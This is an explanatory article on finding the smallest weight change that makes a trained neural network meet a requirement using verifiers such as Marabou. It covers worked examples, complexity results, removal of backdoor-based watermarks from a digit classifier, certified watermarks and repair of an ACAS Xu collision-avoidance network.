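# Minimal modification of deep neural networks using verification tools

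## The problem: changing a trained network as little as possible

Minimal modification is the task of finding the smallest change to a trained neural network's weights that makes the network meet a stated requirement. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets automatically from examples. After training, people often want to change one part of the network's behaviour and keep the rest. In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) formulated this as a mathematical problem. They solved a restricted form of it with a verifier, a program that either proves that a network has a stated property or returns an input that violates it.

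One of the two practical needs behind the work concerns watermarks. Companies that train networks often sell them nearly finished to customers, who then adjust the weights for their own purposes, a step known as fine-tuning. To protect its fees, the seller can watermark a network by training it to label a secret set of inputs in an unexpected way. A copy that gives the same odd labels is evidence of where it came from. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, the seller wants to know how large a change it takes to erase the watermark, by accident or on purpose.

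The other need is repair. An engineer who finds a fault in a trained network can retrain it, but retraining is expensive, some customers cannot do it at all, and the new network may behave differently on many inputs that the old one handled correctly. Both the engineer and the owner want to know the smallest change to the weights that would make the network give different answers on certain known inputs, though the engineer hopes this change is small and the owner hopes it is large.

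### A network small enough to compute by hand

These networks arrange their neurons in layers. Each neuron after the input layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, with one weight per connection. Most networks also add a constant, called the bias, to each sum, but the example below has none. Neurons in the hidden layers, between the input and output layers, then apply ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Output neurons do not apply ReLU. In a classifier, each output neuron represents one label, and the network assigns the label with the highest output.

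Goldberger and colleagues use an example with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Writing x₁ and x₂ for the inputs, h₁ and h₂ for the hidden values and y₁ and y₂ for the outputs, the network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂),

y₁ = h₁ − h₂ and y₂ = −h₁ + h₂.

For the input (3, 4), the first hidden sum is 3 − 8 = −5, which ReLU turns into 0, and the second is 6 − 4 = 2. The hidden values (0, 2) give the outputs (−2, 2). The second output is higher, so the network assigns label 2.

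### What a verifier decides

A verification query specifies a region of inputs and a region of outputs, and the verifier checks whether the network maps any input in the first region to an output in the second. Users normally choose an output region that represents unwanted behaviour. If such an input exists, the verifier returns SAT (satisfiable) and gives the input as a counterexample. If none exists, it returns UNSAT, which means the network behaves properly on the whole input region.

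For the small network, we can answer a verification query by hand. The query is whether any input within 0.5 of (3, 4) in each coordinate makes the first output at least as high as the second. For these inputs, x₁ − 2x₂ is at most −3.5, so h₁ is always 0, and 2x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.5, so h₂ is always positive. The second output is therefore always higher, and the answer is UNSAT. With a margin of 1 instead of 0.5, the answer is SAT, because the input (2, 5) makes both hidden neurons 0 and the outputs tie.

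This kind of reasoning becomes impractical for larger networks because of the ReLUs. Each ReLU is either active, passing its sum on, or inactive, giving zero. Fixing the state of every ReLU leaves only linear relations, so the query becomes a linear program, which means minimizing a linear quantity subject to linear equations or inequalities. Algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the program's size. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and a verifier may have to check a great many of them.

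Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, which means most computer scientists believe no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it. Their conclusion was right, but the proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) closed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. One half of the repaired proof is the observation just made, that a linear program can quickly check a guess about the state of every ReLU. The other half translates 3SAT, a standard hard problem that asks whether a list of true-or-false clauses can all be made true at once, into a question about a network. Network inputs are real numbers, but 3SAT variables have only two possible values. Sälzer and Lange therefore use the expression ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which equals zero only when x is 0 or 1, and require it to be zero for each input. The corresponding part of the 2017 proof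 allowed other values.

The problem is already hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. But Sälzer and Lange also show that it can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound. This matters for the modification problem because the choice of which weights to change determines how many ReLUs the verifier has to handle.

The 2020 work uses Marabou, an open-source verifier that began as a rewrite of Reluplex (Wu, Isac and colleagues, *Marabou 2.0*, 2024). *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026) describes the basic search. Marabou first sets the ReLUs aside and gives the linear constraints to a linear-programming solver. If the solver finds a contradiction, the query is UNSAT. If it finds values for all the neurons, Marabou checks whether they satisfy every ReLU. If they do, the query is SAT; otherwise, Marabou picks a ReLU and splits the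 query into an active and an inactive case. The original query is UNSAT only if every branch ends in a contradiction. Bounds on the neurons' values often show whether a ReLU is active or inactive without a split, which keeps the tree of cases well below its worst-case size.

Marabou is still used and developed, though it no longer leads the field. In VNN-COMP, the yearly contest for such tools, it came second in 2023 and, according to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024), third of eight in 2024. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools, and Marabou is not among them. The winner in both 2024 and 2025 was α,β-CROWN, which runs much of its work on graphics processors. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned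 Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) extends Marabou to reuse the dead ends found in one query when solving the next, which made it up to 1.9 times faster on series of related queries. A search for the smallest change to a network also produces a series of related queries.

### Watermarks and the two test networks

The watermarks in the 2020 experiments come from *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018), which makes them out of backdoors. A backdoor is a set of inputs to which a network gives labels that somebody chose in advance. *Have You Stolen My Model?* (2018) describes how to install one by adding the inputs, with their chosen labels, to the training data. This relies on the network having enough spare capacity to memorise them alongside its real task. An attacker could use a backdoor to make a self-driving car misread what its camera sees,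 but an owner can use one as a signature by keeping the inputs secret and later running them through a suspected copy.

Researchers still use backdoor marks. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) puts them into models that control robots, and in its tests the mark was still detectable after fine-tuning on a different set of tasks. Such tests cover only the fine-tuning runs that were tried, so some other change, perhaps a much smaller one, might have removed the mark. Finding the provably smallest change that removes it could answer that question.

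Goldberger and colleagues tried their method on two networks. For watermarks, they trained a small classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. For repair, they used one of the 45 networks in a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of these networks has five inputs, 300 ReLUs and five outputs. The outputs are scores for five turning advisories, and the lowest score marks the best one.

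### The exact problem

Ordinary verification looks for an input to a fixed network, whereas Goldberger and colleagues hold the inputs fixed and look for a network.

The *modification problem* starts from a network N, a finite set of inputs x₁, …, xₙ, a requirement Q on the labels of those inputs, and a limit δ > 0. The task is to find a network N′ whose labels N′(x₁), …, N′(xₙ) satisfy Q and whose distance from N is at most δ. If N already satisfies Q, N itself is a solution. The *minimal modification problem* is to find a network that satisfies Q and is as close to N as possible. Several networks may be equally close. For a repair, Q specifies the correct label of each faulty input. For the removal of a watermark, Q requires only that the new label differ from the old one.

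Distance needs a definition too. N and N′ must have the same layers with the same number of neurons in each, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. The L1 distance is then the sum of the absolute differences between counterparts, and the L∞ distance is the largest single difference. Goldberger and colleagues illustrate both with a second version of the small network:

| Connection | Original weight | New weight | Absolute change |
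|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ to h₁ | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ to h₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ to h₁ | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| x₂ to h₂ | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| h₁ to y₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| h₁ to y₂ | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| h₂ to y₁ | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| h₂ to y₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4, the L1 distance, and its largest entry is 1, the L∞ distance. Once one weight has moved by 1, all the others can move by up to 1 without increasing the L∞ distance, but each of those movements increases the L1 distance. Minimizing the L1 distance therefore often puts the whole change into a few weights.

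Neither distance measures what a change does to the labels. The new network in the table has six altered weights, yet for the input (3, 4) its hidden values are (0, 1) and its outputs are (−1, 1), so the label is still 2. Suppose the requirement is y₁ ≥ y₂ at (3, 4), which a tie satisfies. Lowering one weight of the original network, the one from x₂ to h₂, from −1 to −1.5 meets this requirement, because the second hidden sum becomes 6 − 6 = 0 and both outputs are 0. That change has size 0.5 by either distance.

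This distance can be used to measure the strength of a watermark. Goldberger and colleagues call a set of watermarks δ-resilient if every network within distance δ of the original still gives all of them their original labels. The size of the smallest change that relabels at least one watermark is therefore the limit of the set's resilience.

### What the guarantee covers

A solution to the minimal modification problem guarantees that the new network meets the requirement on the listed inputs and that no smaller change would have achieved this. The second guarantee covers only the changes that the search considers, which in the 2020 method are changes to a single layer, and it holds only up to the small tolerance at which the search stops.

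The first promise is easier to check than the second, since anyone can run the new network on the listed inputs. The second depends on the verifier being correct when it returns UNSAT, meaning that no smaller change works. Relying on the verifier is reasonable, but Brix and colleagues record that the Marabou version entered in 2024 could miss existing counterexamples on one benchmark of image networks, which were of a more complicated type than those discussed here. Marabou can now also produce a proof of an UNSAT answer for a separate program to check, though the size of such a proof can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025).

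Neither guarantee covers inputs outside the list, and the change of one weight from −1 to −1.5 affects many of them. In the original network, the input (2, 3) has hidden values (0, 1) and clearly gets label 2. After the change, both hidden values are 0 and the outputs tie. The same happens throughout the wedge of the plane where x₁ is positive and x₂ is at least 4/3 of x₁ but less than twice x₁. The requirement covered only one point on the edge of this wedge.

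Goldberger and colleagues look for the smallest change because, they argue, it is less likely to disturb the network on other inputs, where its behaviour is acceptable. The argument has some merit, since a network's outputs vary continuously with its weights, and so any label that wins by a clear margin survives a sufficiently small change. But how small the change must be depends on the input and on which weights move, and the distance between the old and new weights doesn't account for either. The argument is a heuristic with no theorem behind it, and some small weight changes in the 2020 experiments on MNIST did widespread damage.

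## Computing the smallest change with a verifier

The direct approach is to treat the change to every weight as an unknown and minimize the size of these changes. In the small network, let w₁ to w₈ be the changes to the eight weights, in the order of the table above. For the input (3, 4), the first output becomes

y₁ = (1 + w₅) · ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5) + (−1 + w₇) · ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2).

The second output contains the same two ReLU terms, with the factors −1 + w₆ and 1 + w₈. Even when we know the state of every ReLU, the formula contains products of unknowns, such as w₁w₅, so the remaining problem is not a linear program. Each additional layer adds another unknown factor to these products. Goldberger and colleagues avoid products of unknowns by allowing only one layer to change.

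### One layer at a time

Suppose that only the hidden layer of the small network may change. For the input (3, 4), the two hidden sums are 3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5 and 3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2, where w₁ to w₄ are the weight changes. As in any network, these sums multiply unknown values by known constants and add another constant, so we can build a new network whose inputs are the four weight changes. Its first-layer weights are 3 and 4, the coordinates of the old input. Its biases are −5 and 2, the old hidden sums, and its output layer is a copy of the old one. For any four weight changes, the new network computes the modified network's outputs at (3, 4).

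The same construction works for any layer of a deeper network. The layers before the modified one don't change, so running the input through them once gives the constants the construction uses. The new network keeps all the layers after the modified one.

The verifier checks whether any weight changes between −δ and δ make y₁ at least as high as y₂. Here SAT means that such changes exist, and the verifier returns their values. UNSAT proves that no change of up to δ in this layer is enough.

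A binary search then finds the smallest δ. It starts with one value that is too small and one that is large enough, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the boundary. In the small network, y₁ ≥ y₂ holds exactly when h₁ ≥ h₂, so the condition is

ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5) ≥ ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2).

Changes of up to δ can lower the second sum to 2 − 7δ and raise the first to 7δ − 5. At δ = 2/7, about 0.286, the second sum reaches 0, so both hidden neurons are 0 and the outputs tie. A binary search between 0 and 1 would test 0.5 (SAT), 0.25 (UNSAT), 0.375 (SAT), 0.3125 (SAT), 0.28125 (UNSAT) and so on. Ten queries narrow the range to less than 0.001.

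### Ties and margins

The answer 2/7 relies on counting a tie as a success, but the modified network might break the tie by assigning label 2. For label 1 to win outright, h₁ must be positive, which requires 7δ > 5. The change must therefore exceed 5/7 (about 0.714), which is two and a half times the first answer.

If the correct output must strictly win, there is also no smallest change, because 5/7 gives a tie and every larger value works. The usual remedy is to require a margin. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) requires the correct output to lead by at least a small number μ, set to 0.1 in its example. In the small network, requiring y₁ ≥ y₂ + 0.1 gives a smallest change of 5.05/7, about 0.721.

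The two answers differ so much because a ReLU gives exactly 0 for every negative sum. A change of size between 2/7 and 5/7 can at best switch off both hidden neurons. In most networks, requiring a small margin probably increases the smallest change only slightly, but a query that allows ties doesn't show which networks are exceptions.

### The output layer as a linear program

If only the output layer may change, no ReLUs remain. The hidden values for (3, 4) stay at (0, 2), so the outputs are y₁ = 2(−1 + w₇) and y₂ = 2(1 + w₈). For the L∞ distance, the whole problem is a linear program:

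minimize M, subject to −M ≤ wᵢ ≤ M for i = 5, …, 8 and 2(−1 + w₇) ≥ 2(1 + w₈).

The last constraint simplifies to w₇ − w₈ ≥ 2. The smallest possible M is therefore 1, with w₇ = 1 and w₈ = −1. A linear-programming solver finds this minimum without a binary search. The outputs tie again, but this time requiring a margin of 0.1 raises the smallest M only to 1.025.

A linear program can minimize the L1 distance there too, but Goldberger and colleagues mistakenly write that the absolute values prevent this, so they give those problems to a verifier that supports absolute values. The standard technique adds a variable tᵢ for each weight change wᵢ, with the constraints tᵢ ≥ wᵢ and tᵢ ≥ −wᵢ, and minimizes the sum of the tᵢ. The constraints keep each tᵢ at or above |wᵢ|, and minimizing the sum lowers it to exactly |wᵢ|. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, point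 out that extra variables allow a linear program to minimize either distance. They use this in a method that alters the type of network so that repairing any layer becomes a linear program. The mistake by Goldberger and colleagues probably limited the 2020 watermark experiments, which removed up to 100 watermarks at once with the L∞ distance but only five with L1.

When changes are measured by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, a formula sometimes gives the smallest one. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive such a formula for changes to a single layer. It requires the later layers to be invertible near the values in question, so that a desired output determines what the modified layer must produce. The output layer meets this condition trivially because no layers follow it, and the formula again gives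 w₇ = 1 and w₈ = −1. For ReLU networks in general, the formula gives only an upper limit on the smallest change.

### Choosing the layer, the distance and the inputs

The smallest change depends heavily on these choices, as the small network shows:

| Layer changed | Distance | Smallest change if a tie counts | Change needed for label 1 to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | L∞ | 2/7 | more than 5/7 |
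| Hidden | L1 | 1/2 | more than 7/4 |
| Output | L∞ | 1 | more than 1 |
| Output | L1 | 2 | more than 2 |

The smaller change is always in the hidden layer here, but not in general. In a five-layer network that Evans and Tanner tested, the smallest Euclidean change was 0.421 in the first layer and about 0.105 in each of the last two. Finding the smallest single-layer change requires solving the problem for every layer and comparing the results.

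The L∞ distance suits an owner who expects fine-tuning to change every weight a little, while the L1 distance suits an engineer who wants to change few weights.

The list of inputs can include correctly classified ones whose labels the repair should preserve. Each input adds a copy of the constructed network, with its own constants and ReLUs, and all copies share the same unknown weight changes. Setting the weight between x₂ and h₂ to −1.5 left the input (2, 3) with a tie. To protect it, we can add a second copy and require that (2, 3) keep label 2. Switching off the second hidden neuron no longer works, and the L∞ change to the hidden layer must exceed 17/22, about 0.77. One solution is w₁ = w₃ = 0.78, w₂ = −0.78 and w₄ = 0.19. The query now has four ReLUs instead of two.

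A requirement that doesn't specify the new label adds more cases. In a network with ten labels, a watermark can be removed by changing its label to any of the other nine, but each linear program can handle only one new label per watermark. One watermark therefore takes nine linear programs, and k watermarks take up to 9ᵏ, unless the user chooses the new labels in advance.

### How the difficulty grows

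A query contains the ReLUs in the modified layer and all later layers, repeated for each input. Refaeli and Katz used a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 20 neurons each. With one input, modifying the first layer leaves 120 ReLUs in the query, modifying the last hidden layer leaves 20, and modifying the output layer leaves none. With ten inputs, the first-layer query has 1,200 ReLUs. It also has 15,680 unknown weight changes, because each of the layer's 20 neurons receives 784 pixel values.

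In the worst case, the verifier's running time grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that repairing even a single layer of an ordinary network is NP-hard, unless it is a linear output layer. But queries are easier when δ is small, because bounds alone then determine whether more of the ReLUs are active or inactive. At δ = 0.25, for example, the first hidden sum of the small network cannot exceed −3.25, so that neuron must be inactive.

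*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that, under a standard assumption about randomized algorithms, no verifier that always gives the right answer can have a polynomial expected running time on every network, even when random noise shifts every weight. This holds for networks with a single hidden layer. The hard cases are therefore not all rare arrangements of weights that a little noise would destroy. The theorem concerns verification, not modification, and typical trained networks may still be much easier to verify than the worst ones.

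Allowing several layers to change makes the problem harder in a different way. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, considers whether a network whose weights may each vary within a given interval can produce an output in a given region for some choice of weights and input. This problem is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. ∃ℝ contains NP and is probably larger.

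Wurm's result holds even for networks without ReLUs, for which ordinary verification is a linear program, and even when the intervals are very narrow. The products of unknown weights are enough to make the problem hard. The proof needs only one fixed input, so it applies directly to the modification problem. Unless ∃ℝ equals NP, no reformulation can turn the general problem into a query of manageable size for verifiers like Marabou. Restricting changes to one layer keeps the problem within NP.

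The proof requires some weights to appear on two connections, as in convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across an image. Wurm leaves open the case in which every connection has its own weight, as in the small network and the digit classifiers discussed here. If a repair has to hold for every input in a region, the problem is to decide whether a single choice of weights works for all of those inputs, and Wurm shows only that this problem belongs to a still larger class.

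Evans and Tanner give a bound for changes to all layers at once, which takes less computation but is looser. If the outputs move by at most L times the Euclidean size of the weight change, a label that leads by γ stays the same under every change smaller than γ/(√2 · L). They tested this on one image with ResNet18, removing a growing share of the network's weights. The bound guaranteed the label up to 10 percent removal, and the label changed at 17 percent. They estimated L numerically, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

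### Changing several layers with 3M-DNN

Evans and Tanner retrained a ten-layer network without ReLUs to give one training point a new label, with a penalty for moving away from the old weights. The more layers they allowed to change, the smaller the total Euclidean change became. In the small network, however, the L∞ answers remain 2/7 and 5/7 even if all eight weights may change.

Refaeli and Katz built a tool, 3M-DNN, that changes several layers by solving a series of single-layer problems. It cuts the network in two at a hidden layer, called the separation layer, and proposes new values for the neurons there. The first part of the network must produce these values from the original input, and the second part must turn them into the correct label. The tool changes one layer in each part, using the 2020 method with Marabou, so cutting the network in more places allows more layers to change.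 With two parts, the size of the total change is the sum of the two changes for L1 and the larger of them for L∞.

Refaeli and Katz give the example of a network with one input, three hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs. For the input 1, the outputs are (11, −11), and the repair must make the second output exceed the first by 0.1. Repairing the network by changing a single layer takes an L1 change of 2.21. Refaeli and Katz instead split the network at the second hidden layer, whose values are (0.01, 100), and require them to be (0, 100). This takes a change of 0.01 in the first part and 2.1 in the second, a total of 2.11.

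An even smaller change, totaling 2.02, is possible. Setting a weight of 0.01 between the second and third hidden layers to zero changes the third layer's values from (10, 1) to (10, 0). Changing one output weight by 2.01 then gives the outputs (10, 10.1). 3M-DNN can't find this solution with the cut at the second hidden layer, because both altered layers are in the second part.

Even for a given cut, there are infinitely many possible values for the separation layer. The tool therefore considers only changes on a grid with a chosen step size, and it searches the grid in one of three ways:

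- Random search picks grid points at random and serves as a baseline.
- Greedy search starts from no change at the separation layer, tests every move of one step in one neuron's value, and takes the cheapest. With 20 neurons, each round tests 40 moves, and each move requires two single-layer problems.
- Monte Carlo tree search simulates sequences of moves before choosing one. It can get past points where every single step looks worse, which matters because the cost may have several local minima.

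If the list contains several inputs, the tool shifts the separation layer's values by the same amount for all of them, which rules out further solutions. It returns the best modification found before a time limit. This modification corrects the listed inputs but is not guaranteed to be the smallest.

Refaeli and Katz tested the tool on their digit classifier, which has eight layers including input and output, using the L∞ distance and a limit of 1,000 seconds per repair. In 100 repairs of one input each, the average change was 0.152 with random search, 0.0133 with greedy search and 0.0139 with tree search. They then compared greedy two-layer repair with changing the output layer alone, on 2,000 repairs of one input and 2,000 of two:

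| Inputs to correct | Layers changed | Average change | Average accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two | 0.0305 | 93.97% |
| 1 | Output only | 0.0307 | 93.94% |
| 2 | Two | 0.0459 | 91.78% |
| 2 | Output only | 0.0464 | 91.63% |

Compared with the output-layer method, the two-layer search reduced the average change by less than 1 percent for one input and about 1 percent for two, though Refaeli and Katz call its results superior. For one input, it also led to three more correct images out of 10,000. It took longer than the output-layer method, which usually finished within a minute. Greedy search starts with no change at the separation layer, and the best repair at that starting point is the output-layer one, so these small gains are all that the search added.

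The best two-layer changes could still be much better than the best one-layer changes, because the search used a step size of 0.5 and could have missed good solutions close to its starting point. Nobody knows the true two-layer minimum for these repairs. Adding a third layer made the search even harder. In the only three-layer run, the tool had an hour for a single input and found a change of 0.251, larger than any of the 2,000 output-layer changes for one input.

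## Two uses: testing watermarks and repairing a collision-avoidance network

Since δ-resilience requires every watermark to keep its label, a set of watermarks is only as resilient as its weakest member.

### Removing watermarks from a digit classifier

Goldberger and colleagues trained a classifier with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 150 neurons and 10 outputs to recognize MNIST digits and to memorize 100 watermark images. It labeled 97 percent of ordinary digits correctly. For each watermark, they then looked for the smallest change to the 1,500 output-layer weights that would make the network label that watermark differently.

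When the L∞ distance was minimized, removing one watermark took an average change of 0.34 and lowered accuracy on ordinary digits to 87 percent. When the L1 distance was minimized, the average change was 27.95 and accuracy averaged 94 percent, though one removal cut it to 56 percent. Some watermarks were harder to remove than others, with L∞ changes ranging from 0.30 to 0.38 and L1 changes from 21.56 to 35.91.

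The new label was always the runner-up, the label with the second-highest output in the original network. Goldberger and colleagues report this as an observation, but it follows from a short calculation. Let h be the list of hidden values for the watermark, and let g be the current label's lead over some other label. Raising a weight between a hidden neuron and the other label raises that label's output by the weight change times the neuron's value. Lowering a weight between a hidden neuron and the current label reduces g in the same way. The hidden values all come from ReLUs, so none of them is negative.

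If every weight may move by up to δ, the best choice is to raise all the weights to the other label by δ and lower all those to the current label by δ. This closes the gap by 2δ times the sum of the hidden values, so

smallest L∞ change = g / (2 · sum of h).

For the L1 distance, one unit of weight change closes the gap by at most the largest hidden value. The cheapest solution therefore changes a weight from that neuron and leaves the rest alone:

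smallest L1 change = g / (largest h).

Only the gap g depends on the choice of new label, so switching to the runner-up, which has the smallest gap, requires the smallest change. In the small network, the input (3, 4) has hidden values (0, 2) and outputs (−2, 2), so the gap is 4. The formulas give 4/(2 · 2) = 1 and 4/2 = 2, the same minima as the linear program.

The formulas also explain why, for one watermark that Goldberger and colleagues illustrate, the L1 solution changed a single weight while the L∞ solution changed almost all 1,500. Removing the watermark requires changes to at most 300 weights, those that lead to the two labels involved. The others moved because L∞ minimizes only the largest change, and moving them did not increase it. Linear-programming solvers usually return a corner of the set of permitted solutions, and at any corner of this program at least 1,492 of the 1,500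 weights have moved by the full amount. The unnecessary changes also affect ordinary digits, so some of the fall to 87 percent was probably avoidable. A second linear program could keep the largest change at its minimum and minimize the sum of the changes.

The L1 solution changes one weight by about 28, which affects every image that activates the hidden neuron connected to that weight. Accuracy hardly changes if few digits activate the neuron but can fall sharply if many do, which presumably explains the worst case of 56 percent.

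Goldberger and colleagues conclude that a resilient watermark needs a large gap, but the size of the hidden values matters just as much. Doubling all the weights and biases of the hidden layer and halving all the output weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But the hidden values are now twice as large, so half as large a change to the output layer is enough to remove a watermark. Comparing two watermarking schemes by these distances is therefore meaningful only if the networks have weights of similar scale.

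### Removing many watermarks at once

Goldberger and colleagues also removed arbitrary groups of watermarks together:

| Watermarks removed | Average L∞ change | Average accuracy | Average L1 change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 87% | 27.95 | 94% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 79% | 51.12 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.79 | 59% | 118.09 | 86% |
| 25 | 1.86 | 9% | not tested | not tested |
| 100 | 2.18 | 5% | not tested | not tested |

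The change needed varied widely around these averages. Some pairs needed an L∞ change of 0.30, no more than the easiest single watermark, while one pair needed 1.83. Two watermarks probably conflict when they have similar hidden values but need opposite changes, for instance one from label 3 to 8 and the other from 8 to 3.

Removing all 100 watermarks left an accuracy of about 5 percent, which is worse than guessing among ten digits. Goldberger and colleagues conclude that 100 watermarks are enough to protect this network. But one of their L1 results casts doubt on this, because a change aimed at five watermarks removed 80 of the 100 without any significant loss of accuracy. An unrelated network would match about ten of the watermark labels by chance, so the 20 remaining matches would be much weaker evidence of ownership than the original 100.

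A thief wants to keep the network accurate but has no reason to keep the weight change small. The poor accuracy after the smallest L∞ changes therefore doesn't show that every way of removing the watermarks makes the network inaccurate.

### From an upper bound to a guarantee

The definition of δ-resilience covers changes to every layer, but the experiments changed only the output layer. They produced a network at distance 0.30 that had lost a watermark, so the watermark set's L∞ resilience is at most 0.30. A smaller change to another layer might also remove a watermark. In the small network, the required change is only 2/7 in the hidden layer, compared with 1 in the output layer.

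Other work suggests that such shortcuts are common. *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2023) found many networks without the watermark close to the watermarked one. Random changes are a poor way to find them. *Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested SleeperMark, a watermark for image generators. Random weight changes had to reach a magnitude of 0.009 to cause a noticeable drop in detection, while a change of 0.0003 caused a significant drop when its direction was chosen to do the most harm.

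An owner needs a lower bound, a distance within which no change to any layer can remove the watermark. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) provides one for a modified ownership test, which uses many noisy copies of the suspected network instead of running the watermarks through it once. The tester adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to all the weights of each copy and records the share of watermarks that the copy labels as the owner intended. The test result is the median share.

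Let q(p, θ) be the value below which a fraction p of these shares fall when the weights before noise are θ, so that q(½, θ) is the median. Then, apart from technicalities about ties,

q(½, θ + d) ≥ q(Φ(−ε/σ), θ)

for every weight change d of Euclidean size less than ε. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For σ = 1 and ε = 1, Φ(−1) is about 0.16. If at least 84 percent of the noisy copies of the original recognize half the watermarks or more, the median copy of any network within distance 1 also recognizes at least half. The reason is that moving the weights by ε only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. An outcome with a probability of 16 percent in one cloud can have a probability of at most 50 percent in the other.

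To make the watermarks withstand the noise, Bansal and colleagues also add noise to the weights during training. They used ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, and estimated the shares from 10,000 noisy copies. With σ = 1 and watermarks made by printing text on images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they could guarantee the following:

| Euclidean size of the change | Watermarks certain to remain in the median copy |
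|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 93% |
| 1.0 | 51% |
| 1.2 | 5% |

This lowered ordinary accuracy from 89.3 to 86.0 percent. More noise (σ = 1.2) improved the guarantee to 98 percent at distance 1 but lowered accuracy to about 84 percent.

These distances are large when judged by the worst damage a change of that size can do, but small compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The most damaging changes that Bansal and colleagues found cut the network's accuracy to 67 percent at distance 1 and to 8 percent at distance 1.8, so a guarantee beyond 1.8 would protect a network that an attacker could already have made useless. Most changes of that size do far less damage, however. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights by 2.85 in its first pass through the data at a low learning rate, and by almost 20 at a rate ten times higher, so it leaves the guaranteed range almost at once.

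The test also requires the weights of the suspected network. If a suspect only lets users submit images and see the labels, the owner can still try the watermarks, but the guarantee doesn't cover the results, which can be much worse. After 50 passes of fine-tuning at the low rate on CIFAR-10, the noisy median still recognized every watermark, while the fine-tuned network itself recognized only 9 percent.

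Bansal and colleagues criticize the 2020 method for scaling poorly, since its watermark experiment used a network with only 150 hidden neurons. The criticism applies to changes in earlier layers, but for one watermark and the output layer, the formulas need only the values of the last hidden layer, which can be computed by running the network once. An owner could calculate this upper bound for ResNet-18 in moments, along with the lower bound for the noisy test.

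Later work extends the guarantees to other distances and other kinds of model. *Dimension-independent Certified Neural Network Watermarks via Mollifier Smoothing* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) points out that Gaussian noise gives no useful guarantee for distances such as L∞ when a network has many weights. It averages over nearby networks in a different way, so that the guaranteed distance doesn't shrink as the number of weights grows, for every Lp distance from L1 to L∞. *IPCert* (Jiang, Fang and Gong, 2023) also applies randomized smoothing to fingerprints, which identify a model without a planted watermark.

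Qi and colleagues applied certified watermarks to Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model. They added more noise to the layers that fine-tuning changes most. This raised the guaranteed distance, on a normalized scale, from 0.81 to 1.48 with the same total noise. The verifier still needs a copy of the suspected model's weights.

Another approach guarantees resistance to specific kinds of change instead of all changes up to a given size. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025) places the watermark in certain frequency components of a convolutional network's filters. It proves that these components remain stable during fine-tuning and that the owner can still detect them after someone rescales or reorders the filters. Rescaling can move the weights a long way without changing what the network computes, as in the doubling and halving above, so a guarantee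 based on distance alone may not cover it.

### Repairing the collision-avoidance network

For a repair, correcting a list of known faults may not be enough. Goldberger and colleagues wanted one of the ACAS Xu networks to satisfy a safety property, which requires it to advise a weak turn or no turn whenever the inputs meet certain conditions. A verifier had already found an input that violated the property. The conditions describe a continuous region, but the 2020 method handles only a finite list of inputs. They therefore used counterexample-guided repair:

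1. Start a list with the known counterexample.
2. Find the smallest change to the original network that corrects every input on the list.
3. Ask the verifier whether the changed network satisfies the property on the whole region. If it does, stop. Otherwise, add the new counterexample to the list and return to step 2.

If this loop ends, it produces the smallest repair among the allowed changes. The final network satisfies the property on the whole region, so the final change is a valid repair. Every other valid repair also corrects the inputs on the list, and the final change is the smallest one that does.

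For the ACAS Xu network, Goldberger and colleagues allowed changes to the output layer and minimized the L1 distance. The first two modifications each changed one weight and the third changed two, none by more than about 0.003. They stopped the loop after several days, before the verifier had finished checking the third modification. The counterexamples were far apart, which suggested that the fault was not confined to a small part of the region.

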